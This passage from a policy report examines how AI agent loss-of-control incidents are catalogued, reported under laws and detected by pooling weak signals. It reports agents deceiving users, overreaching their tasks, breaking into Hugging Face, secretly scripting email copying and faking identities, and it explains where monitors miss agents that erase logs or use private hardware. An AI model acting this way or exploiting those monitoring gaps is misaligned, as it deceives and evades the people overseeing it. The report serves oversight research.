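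The summer figures also suggest that incidents have not risen steadily. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure, and over 1,600 so far in 2026. July's rate was about ten a day, the same as in February and early March, so the count must have fallen by roughly half by June and then recovered. The Hugging Face break-in became public in mid-July and could have encouraged people to post. The Observatory may also have changed its methods since March. It reports that a growing share of incidents are severe, which attention alone would not obviously explain.

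People probably encountered more of this behaviour in early 2026 than in late 2025, mainly because they used more agents. The figures don't show that a given agent became more likely to scheme. Many of the cases may not be scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that systems that misunderstood their instructions could have caused the worst harms they found, such as deleted databases.

### Two smaller collections

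METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller catalogue with more detail per case. By June 2026 it listed 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

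These proportions aren't rates. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it had found there. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That imbalance probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

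METR notes that no agent in the catalogue's 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to appear in such a catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which an agent caused harm its operator did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger had 59 entries on 30 October, with incidents dating from July 2025 to September 2026. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12%, about seven cases, gave the exact model and version, which is too few to work out which model causes the most trouble.

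| Collection | Main source | Size | Cases it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News articles | About 18,700 incidents and hazards | Technical failures that make a dull story |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X with images or shared chats | 698 incidents in five months | Confidential work, tests, and anything without a screenshot |
| METR's catalogue | Evaluations and developers' reports | 44 incidents | Failures that developers did not notice or publish |
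| Manifold's ledger | Public disclosures | 59 incidents | Harm that nobody disclosed |

The overlap between the collections seems small so far. The Observatory excludes experiments, while nearly half of METR's cases come from METR's own tests. The Amazon outage of December 2025 is in the Observatory's data and also meets Manifold's criteria. The Hugging Face break-in meets Manifold's criteria too, but it happened after METR's June update, and the Observatory might exclude it because it began as a test. The exact overlap is hard to determine because the collections have no common case numbers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that incident reporting could follow the model of software flaw disclosures, in which each publicly known flaw gets a number that every security company uses.

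A case can enter any of these collections only if somebody noticed it, realised that an AI system was involved and was willing to say so. A case involving an agent whose owner has died would probably meet none of these conditions. A cloud host that closed the agent's account for non-payment could report only an unpaid bill. The grain merchants' rota could not appear in any of the collections either, because no single merchant saw anything wrong.

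The published cases also leave out most of what an investigator would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three types: system factors, such as training and built-in instructions; contextual factors, such as the web pages an agent reads; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. An agent that emails a client list to a stranger may have obeyed a malicious instruction on a web page or confused two people with the same surname, and the email would look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the agent's reasoning, the pages it read and details of its tools. Public databases rarely have any of these because companies consider them sensitive. The paper recommends that developers and operators keep such records and give them to investigators on request, but this would not help if investigators could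 not identify the operator.

### Seventy days

In Manifold's ledger, the median delay between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure is 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because the October ledger could not include an August incident that a company discloses in December, or one that it never discloses.

The figure also combines the time taken to notice an incident with the time taken to report it. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, an opinion blog, gives an example in which the two differ. In July, an Anthropic model that was testing websites submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia site. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The blog describes a two-month gap, but Anthropic took over two months to find the incident and then nine days to report it. A rule requiring companies to report within 15 days of discovery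 would not have required an earlier report.

Developers have begun to disclose more incidents voluntarily. In September, OpenAI published six more incidents and announced a system for such disclosures, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). No outsider could have found that case, since nothing had left OpenAI's systems. Such disclosures are valuable because they include near misses, but the company decides which incidents to publish.

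METR wants outsiders to check those decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it could explain an incident only after it was too late to contain it.

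### Who must report to whom

The new AI laws mainly require developers to report incidents, whereas older security laws require reports from the companies that suffer them. This difference matters a great deal when nobody knows whose agent was responsible.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom, and how soon | Are cloud or payment firms covered? | Does it work without a known operator? |
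|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Supplier to a national authority, within 2 to 15 days | Only if they supply or use such a system | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable models (in force) | Developer to the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Only if they are also developers | Only once someone identifies the model |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer to the state's emergency office, within 15 days | Only if they are also developers | Partly, because the public can report too |
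| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developer to a new state office, within 72 hours | Only if they are also developers | Only once someone identifies the model |
| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (in force through national laws) | Infrastructure company to a national authority or emergency team, with a first warning within 24 hours | Cloud hosts, data centres and domain-name operators | Yes |
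| EU financial resilience law, DORA (in force) | Financial firm to its supervisor, with a first notice within 24 hours | Banks, payment firms and crypto firms | Yes |

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so their reporting duty applies to almost nothing yet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives its signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The Hugging Face break-in also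 looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a developer could argue that the rules don't cover an experimental model it never put on the market.

Even these deadlines would be slow in an emergency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that responders might need information within hours or minutes. Ezell and colleagues noted that the third draft of the code called for reports to include a root-cause analysis, although the EU had not yet described how to do one.

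California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers four kinds of *critical safety incident*, three of which require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit the fourth kind, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. If life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

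Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency office. Hugging Face could in principle have reported the break-in there on 16 July, but it would have had to explain why the break-in met the definition without knowing which model was involved. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's law closely follows California's but has a shorter reporting deadline. Reports under the law will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and crypto firms it regulates to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The department would therefore be unusually well placed to compare incident reports from AI developers with those from some financial firms, if its staff were given that task.

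In Europe, the same agent could lead its developer to report to the AI Office, a cloud host to report to a national emergency team and a payment firm to report to a financial supervisor. Each recipient can compare reports of its own kind. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2, DORA and several other laws, so cloud and payment incidents would at least be reported in the same place. But NIS2 and DORA apply to incidents that seriously disrupt or damage a service, so they would not cover an agent that rents a small server and pays for it.

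The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Listed companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they are material, but most of the incidents in these collections would not affect a share price. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Two senators have introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act, according to AI Central. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, reports that a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a loss-of-control incident. The department could use this power only if it learned of the incident in time.

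No international body can compel a developer to report. The OECD has published a common format for describing incidents, but governments and companies don't have to use it.

### What companies may share voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also among the largest cloud hosts, so the forum covers some cloud hosting as well as model development. It has no payment networks or banks as members, and Hugging Face was not a member when agents broke into its systems and it needed to find out whose they were.

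Cybersecurity has older arrangements for sharing reports of attacks. Many industries run an *information sharing and analysis centre*, through which members warn one another. Banks have an especially active one, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. National computer emergency teams do similar work for whole countries and accept reports from victims who don't know who attacked them.

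Such a team could have connected the two companies' evidence from the July incident. If Hugging Face had reported the package server's address and OpenAI had reported the same server's crash, a search for the address would have matched the two reports. But OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of the crash, so the company had little reason to report it.

Competition law limits what rivals can exchange. If the five inference providers in the earlier example shared each customer's daily token use to find the 200 agents, they would also learn one another's sales, which competition authorities in Europe and the United States could treat as collusion. Sharing codes computed from agents' instructions would reveal much less. American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law, so the risk is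 manageable if companies share only what they need to.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including competition claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat. The address of a server used in a break-in would qualify. A record of a customer spending $75 a day on inference without ever pausing probably would not, because steady use is not an attack. Companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat before sharing. Congress let the act lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it for a short term, so a company would want to check that it was in force before relying on it.

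A separate protection for financial firms lets US banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, but it doesn't cover sharing with cloud hosts. If a bank noticed odd payments to thirty hosting firms, it would be protected when asking another bank about them, but not when asking the hosts.

European privacy law is another constraint, because account details and many internet addresses count as personal data. Network security is a legitimate reason to process such data under that law, but the argument for it is strong after a break-in and much weaker when a company is only wondering whether a customer might be an agent with no owner.

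### Proposals for a monitoring body

Several groups want a new organisation to do this work. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that is independent of AI developers and of any single government. National or regional centres would do much of the work under a common framework. The body would start with public evidence and gain access to private records through government AI safety institutes. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropists could fund it immediately, and that stable funding from outside the industry would be the most useful single step.

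Others agree on the need but stress different parts of it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists monitoring of the AI ecosystem among international research priorities. The Observatory's researchers want AI companies to be required to monitor and report serious incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services. According to the news site Common Dreams, they compare the body they have in mind with those that watch for disease outbreaks. Verma (2026) of IST argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers tightened containment after the summer's incidents while the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind.

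The comparison with disease shows what AI incident reporting lacks. Doctors agree on what counts as a case of measles, a laboratory can confirm it, and many countries legally require them to report it. AI incident collections count different things, and often nobody can confirm a case without the operator's logs. A monitoring body would need a common definition and a short standard form before its totals meant much. The form could include addresses, times and codes computed from an agent's instructions, which victims and hosts can often supply without knowing what they are dealing with.

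A reporting body that started with public evidence would be starting with the weaker evidence. Posts on X come mainly from software developers who are watching their agents, whereas the agents of most concern here are unmonitored. Public evidence could still justify asking for more data, which is the role Bollinger and colleagues see for it. They call for formal data-sharing agreements with infrastructure companies, although one of their interviewees doubted that companies would share voluntarily.

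The body could obtain different records depending on whether it belonged to a government. The US Stored Communications Act limits what a cloud host may give the government, but lets the host give a private organisation records that don't include the content of messages. A charity could therefore receive account names and rental times that a federal agency would need a subpoena to see, if contracts and other privacy laws allowed it. The host could still refuse, though, and the charity could not order anyone to switch off an agent.

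## How much can separate weak signals prove when combined?

A monitoring body would mostly receive weak evidence, such as an account that never pauses, a payment nobody can explain or a server whose owner doesn't reply. What this evidence proves depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how common out-of-control agents are among all the accounts examined. It also depends on each signal's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signal is if control has been lost than if it has not. The calculation uses odds, so a chance of one in 100,000 becomes odds of 1 to 99,999:

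odds after three signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an agent that is out of control. A signal appears on 80% of those accounts and 4% of all others, so finding it on an account multiplies the odds that the agent is out of control by 20 and raises the chance to 0.02%. Three such signals multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the chance to 7.4%.

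Multiplying is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that an ordinary account with one of them is no more likely than any other ordinary account to have the next, and likewise for out-of-control accounts. Suppose instead that the third signal overlaps with the other two and appears on 40% of the ordinary accounts that already have both. It then adds a factor of only 2, and the chance is 0.8%. Among 10 million accounts, 100 of them out of control, the results would be:

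| Signals an account must have | Out-of-control accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 400,000 | 0.02% |
| Two, independent | 64 | 16,000 | 0.4% |
| Three, independent | 51 | 640 | 7.4% |
| Three, the last overlapping | 51 | 6,400 | 0.8% |

If each check took an hour, one person could check the 691 accounts in the third row in about five months, but the 6,451 in the last row would take nearly four years. Even the shorter list would justify only a mild response, such as emailing the customers to ask what their accounts are doing. Switching off all 691 accounts would cut off 640 customers who had done nothing wrong. Requiring all three signals also misses 49 of the 100 out-of-control accounts.

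Nobody knows the base rate of escapes, which matters as much as the overlap between the signals. With three independent signals, the chance that an agent has escaped would be 44% if the base rate were one in 10,000, and 0.8% if it were one in a million.

The ratios are uncertain too. A provider can measure how often a signal appears on ordinary accounts by checking a few thousand of them, but it needs confirmed cases to measure how often the signal appears when an agent has escaped control. If four out of five confirmed cases showed the signal, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. If the estimates for all three signals were that uncertain and all erred in the same direction, the 7.4% could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 13%.

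### Why signals overlap

Signals often overlap because they have a common cause. If an account writes text, a machine stays busy and a wallet makes payments all through the night, these may be three records of one program. More records of the same overnight activity would add little information, even if each came from a different company.

Signals can also be stronger together than apart. Suppose half of all ordinary accounts rent a new machine in a given month, but only 1% of those whose owner has gone out of business do so. A new rental on its own then has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, but if the owner has gone out of business, the ratio could be as high as 100. Companies that want to pool evidence would therefore gain most by looking for combinations that ordinary customers rarely produce, such as this one, which they could find by checking a host's rental records against a company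 register.

### Do the records concern the same agent?

The calculation also assumes that all three signals come from one agent. An inference provider may know its customer by an API key, a cloud host by an email address and a bank by a card number. Someone has to establish that these identifiers belong to the same agent before doing the multiplication.

A doubtful match weakens the evidence. If a match is right with probability q, and a wrong match leads to a random account, a signal with a ratio of 20 has an effective ratio of 1 + 19q, which is 10.5 at q = 0.5. If the second and third signals both depended on matches with q = 0.5, the chance would fall from 7.4% to 2.2%.

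A suspicious match is weaker evidence if investigators found it by searching many accounts. Suppose an office's internet address leads to 50 accounts at a cloud host, and the investigator doesn't know which one belongs to the agent. If 4% of ordinary accounts show the signal, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 50 will show it even if no agent has escaped control. Finding one would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost worthless as evidence. Investigators should decide which identifiers count as a match before they look at the signals.

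Better identifiers would help link separate signals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prepare institutions that can match agents' identities across organisations. They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would collect reports from model providers, cloud platforms and other suppliers and coordinate the response. They focus on agents that carry out attacks. These agents may spread their work over several models and companies so that no single observer has enough data. The exchange could also match records of an agent that had escaped control, provided the agent left the same identifier in more than one place.

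### Comparing records without handing them over

Two companies can use *private set intersection* to find the customers they share without showing each other their lists. For example, an inference provider and a cloud host could each list the email addresses of accounts that never pause, then find the addresses that appear on both lists.

1. Each company converts every address into a number and scrambles it with its own secret key.
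2. The companies swap lists, and each scrambles the other's numbers again with its own key.
3. The scrambling gives the same result in either order, so an address on both lists ends up as the same number.
4. The companies compare the doubly scrambled numbers. They learn which addresses they have in common, but nothing about the rest except how many there are.

Exchanging codes computed from the identifiers would be less safe. There are only about 4.3 billion older (IPv4) internet addresses, so a company could compute the code for every one and look up its rival's customers. Codes computed from an agent's instructions are safer because few people could guess a long private text, but changing a single character produces a different code.

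*Secure aggregation* lets a group add up its members' figures without revealing any individual figure. Suppose three dental practices have sent 2, 3 and 2 messages to an unfamiliar address. Each pair of practices agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. With random numbers of 57, 14 and 31, the practices might report 73, −23 and −43. None of these reveals a practice's count, but they add up to 7, the total number of messages. Sixty practices could learn this way that they send 150 messages a week between them, as long as they all counted messages to the same address.

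Neither method would expose the grain merchants, whose agents took turns winning, because that pattern is in the order of their bids. *Secure multi-party computation*, a broader set of techniques, can in principle run any calculation on combined private data, but someone would still have to know what to calculate.

These methods also depend on honest participants. A company could add guessed email addresses to its list to find out who its rival's customers are, or leave out an embarrassing account. A match reveals something about a customer, so the companies still need a legal basis for comparing their lists.

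### What banks gained from pooling

Banks have a similar problem, because money launderers move funds through accounts at several banks and each bank sees only part of the route. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has run two experiments on this problem.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) created a set of artificial payments between people and companies in several countries, including some that were part of planted money laundering schemes. It compared what detection software could find when given data from one bank, one country or all the countries. It also tested four ways for banks to cooperate while protecting customers' data.

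| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Banks pool protected data within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Banks pool protected data across countries | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with countries jointly training a model | About 70% | Close to 80% |
| No pooled data, with banks jointly training a model | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

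The project compares pooled machine learning with fixed rules at a single bank to claim that cooperation can find three times as many launderers. Machine learning at a single bank already found more than twice as many as the rules did. The best pooled result without privacy protection found about 80% of launderers, so pooling multiplied the number found by at most 1.6. Pooling had a clearer effect on false alarms, which machine learning cut by about 40% at single banks and by about 75% with a national view of the data. When banks shared what their models had learned but no data, they did no better on false alarms than machine learning at a single bank.

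Aurora tried to encrypt all the data in a form that computers can still calculate with, but the encrypted data were too large to handle. Instead, it encrypted personal details this way and added random noise to the payment data. The report warns that encrypted details may still count as personal data, since anyone with the key can recover them. Aurora did not test private set intersection.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England, isolates the effect of pooling better because it used the same kind of model throughout. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million payments over a year, and made 1% of the accounts illicit. Banks had detailed data on their own customers. The payment system that connects them had data on every bank's payments, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities. Every detector flagged the 1% of accounts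 it scored as riskiest.

| Who was looking | All illicit accounts found | Accounts in new types of scheme found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks with the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 41% |

Pooling found about 12% more illicit accounts overall and about a quarter more in new types of scheme. It helped most with schemes that spread over many accounts at different banks, which are the closest match to ecosystem-level signals. Banks also did significantly better by using past investigations to learn when to rely on the payment system's score than by simply merging the two scores. Learning from past investigations can correct for overlap between the scores, because it shows how much the second adds to the first.

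### Where the comparison with banks fails

The main difference is how rare the target accounts are. If 1% of the accounts in Hertha's final test were illicit, about half of the flags were correct, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 95. At the earlier base rate of one in 100,000, an equally good detector would be correct in about one of every 1,050 alarms. It would find 49 of the 100 out-of-control accounts and wrongly flag more than 51,000 others.

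The shortage of confirmed cases is almost as serious. Hertha's better detectors were trained on labelled examples of laundering. When the payment system's software had no examples and looked only for unusual accounts, it found 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%, and 92–95% of its flags were false. The three experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about agents' behaviour favoured this kind of search because nobody had past cases to learn from, but Hertha's results suggest it would work badly. Detectors trained on seven types of laundering did find 31% of the accounts in three types that were not in their training data. The incidents of summer 2026 could therefore help train detectors for other kinds of lost control, but they are few and most began as tests by AI companies.

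Matching records is also much easier for banks. Both sides of a payment record the same transaction, and Aurora assumed that every bank's data was complete and used the same fields. Cloud hosts and inference providers have no such shared record. Banks can also tell the payment system whether an alarm was correct, but an inference provider that closes a suspicious account may never find out who was behind it.

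Even for banks, these results come from artificial data. The designers decided how launderers would behave, and Aurora assumed this behaviour would not change. Real launderers adapt, and so might an agent that knew about the monitoring.

### Crime, mistakes, tests and ordinary programs

A likelihood ratio compares lost control with all other causes of a signal combined, which can hide an important alternative cause. Suppose criminals control one in 1,000 of the 10 million accounts, or 10,000 in all, and these accounts show each of the three signals as often as out-of-control ones do. Each signal still has a ratio of almost 20, because criminals are such a small share of customers. But all three signals together would flag 51 out-of-control accounts, about 640 ordinary ones and 5,120 criminal ones. Including the criminal accounts lowers the chance that a flagged account is out of control from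 7.4% to 0.9%.

A fourth signal of the same kind would remove 96% of the ordinary accounts, but only 20% of the criminal ones and 20% of the out-of-control ones, so there would still be 100 criminal accounts for each out-of-control one. The investigator needs evidence that separates out-of-control agents from criminals, even if it doesn't help distinguish either from ordinary accounts.

| Rival explanation | Why it looks similar | Evidence that would support it | Who is likely to have it |
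|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Stolen access and hidden ownership | A person gives the instructions or collects the profit | Inference provider, payment firm |
| Misconfiguration | Runaway loops and forgotten machines | The behaviour began with a change of settings and ends when someone reverses it | Operator, cloud host |
| Authorised test | Real attack techniques | Written permission that names the target and the dates | Tester, owner of the target |
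| Ordinary automation | Constant, repetitive activity | A description of the job from before it started | Operator |

These explanations don't always rule out lost control. The July break-in at Hugging Face began as an authorised test, Anthropic's cases involved a misconfigured test, and an agent can steal. Investigators therefore have to ask whether the explanation covers the particular action. OpenAI had authorised its agents to attack practice targets, which explains why they were attacking something but not why they were inside Hugging Face. A confidential register of current tests and their permitted targets would let a victim quickly check whether a test covered the attack.

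### Behavioural marks after July 2026

Bollinger and colleagues hope to use behaviour to distinguish self-directed agents from human-directed ones. They adapt a formula from research on AI evaluation, p(v | π, θ), the probability that a system with hidden properties θ shows behaviour v in circumstances π. For example, backing up files is normal during office hours but alarming at three in the morning if the copy goes to an outside server. Dividing the probability for a self-directed agent by the probability for a human-directed one would give a likelihood ratio.

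The study calculates no such ratios, and there is barely any data for them. One interviewee said that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping it. Instead, a cybersecurity professional, a threat-modelling researcher and an AI safety researcher judged the proposed marks in interviews. They spoke before July 2026, and at the time there was no well-documented attack by a fully autonomous AI to compare with their expectations.

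| Proposed mark | The interviewees' view | How it fits the incidents of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inhuman speed or rhythm | Unreliable, because an agent can imitate people | Poorly: 17,600 actions over about four days at Hugging Face is three a minute, which a simple script could exceed |
| No purchases from criminal markets | Useful across a whole attack | Partly: OpenAI's agents obtained credentials themselves, but people can do that too |
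| Choices no sensible attacker would make | Useful across a whole attack | Partly: few thieves would break into a company over a benchmark |
| Far more work than the task needs | Among the best | Partly: the effort was huge, but the agents reached only five customer datasets |
| Great skill applied to a trivial goal | Among the best | Well, once someone knows the goal |

The signs the interviewees liked best compare an action with its purpose, which an outsider often doesn't know. A skilled break-in at a large AI platform looks disproportionate only once someone notices that the intruder wanted benchmark material. The cybersecurity professional expected an agent to disguise an entire program where a person would disguise one function. The July agents were thorough in a different way, putting enormous effort into getting in but doing little damage once inside.

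The marks are less useful in Anthropic's cases, where Claude's work was proportionate to its exercise but the targets were real. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. This looks like a human tactic, and attackers did much the same to the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, before planting malicious code that was discovered in 2024.

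Even if these marks were perfect, they would show only that an agent chose its own methods. Hugging Face had worked out by 16 July that an agent had done so, but could not tell whether its owner had lost control. The AI safety researcher in the study expected many incidents to be mixed, with a person setting a broad task and an agent carrying it out in ways nobody had approved. Identifying such cases requires a record of what the person approved.

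### What finding nothing shows

A search that finds no out-of-control agents is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose monitoring catches each case with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that it misses all of twenty cases is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

So a clean report is compatible with twenty escaped agents, though it makes them less likely. Someone who thought beforehand that twenty cases and no cases were equally probable should now put the chance of twenty at about 11%. There would have to be at least 29 hidden cases for the chance of missing them all to fall below 5%.

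Independence matters here too. If the twenty agents all run on the same model and hide in the same way, the monitoring may detect all of them or none. If there is a 10% chance that it works on agents of this kind, there is a 90% chance that it will miss all twenty, so the clean report is very weak evidence that the agents are absent.

Detecting no escaped agents is stronger evidence of their absence when several monitors are combined. If three monitors each catch 10% of cases and miss the rest for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss all twenty agents is about 0.2%. That chance would be much higher if the monitors relied on the same inference providers' records, because all three would miss any agent running on private hardware.

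Researchers also have to estimate the detection rate of 0.1. If they released 50 harmless test agents and the monitoring found five, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3% and 22%. The chance of missing all twenty similar agents would then range from 51% at the lowest rate to under 1% at the highest. A monitoring body that reports finding nothing should therefore publish what it searched and how many of its test agents it found.

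The lack of confirmed cases was misleading in June 2026. Bollinger and colleagues correctly wrote that month that nobody had confirmed a real case of lost control, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs already contained unrecognised evidence from April and May.

### Can anyone apply the warning levels?

If evidence accumulates, governments and companies need to agree when it is serious enough to act on. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly propose a scale for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, has since applied it to the summer's incidents. The scale starts with seven *indicators*, or types of behaviour that could signal lost control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift. An *indication* is documented evidence that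 one of these has occurred. The scale's levels depend on where indications appear and how often.

| Level | Main threshold | Could one company judge it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | No, because it would need everyone's results |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | No, because other companies may have seen them in real use |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator | It can report an incident, but not that the incident is isolated |
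| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency or sophistication | Only the number of indicators in its own system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, or systems that undermine safety mechanisms | Everything except "widespread" |
| 5, emergency | Control measures fail and harm occurs on a large scale, or a system pursues its own aims with cascading effects | It may see the harm without knowing the cause |

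The step from Level 2 to Level 3 depends most on pooled data. Each of the sixty dental practices would see an odd message or two and might reasonably call it an isolated incident. Only the combined count would show a consistent pattern. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says people often dismiss such behaviour in real use as "glitches". That would make the level appear lower than it is.

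Frequency is hard to establish even with pooled data, because more incidents may reflect more use, as with the Loss of Control Observatory's counts. Reaching Level 3 on frequency would require knowing how many agents are in use, which only their suppliers could estimate.

Verma explains in the *Q&A* that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could in theory still reverse the situation. An operator can often judge this for an agent on its own machines. If the agent may have copied itself elsewhere, the operator needs other companies' records to know whether shutting down its own copy would be enough.

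The wording also leaves room for disagreement. The institute placed the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic and AI Security Institute cases at Level 2. But OpenAI's agents acquired resources without authorisation and, on Wijk and colleagues' reading, intended to fool the benchmark's scorer. Someone who counted that intent as deception would have two indicators in one system and could argue for Level 3. Similar failures at several organisations in one summer might also amount to a consistent pattern, if tests that spill into the outside world count as real use. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level, but they reported that all seven indicators had already appeared in settings that included real deployments, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their own thresholds.

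The scale also has no rule for how certain an incident must be before it counts. A monitoring body that counted all 691 accounts with three independent signals might declare incidents widespread and announce Level 4, although about 640 of the accounts would be false alarms. If it counted only confirmed cases, it might find none and leave the level unchanged, even with about 51 agents on its list out of control.
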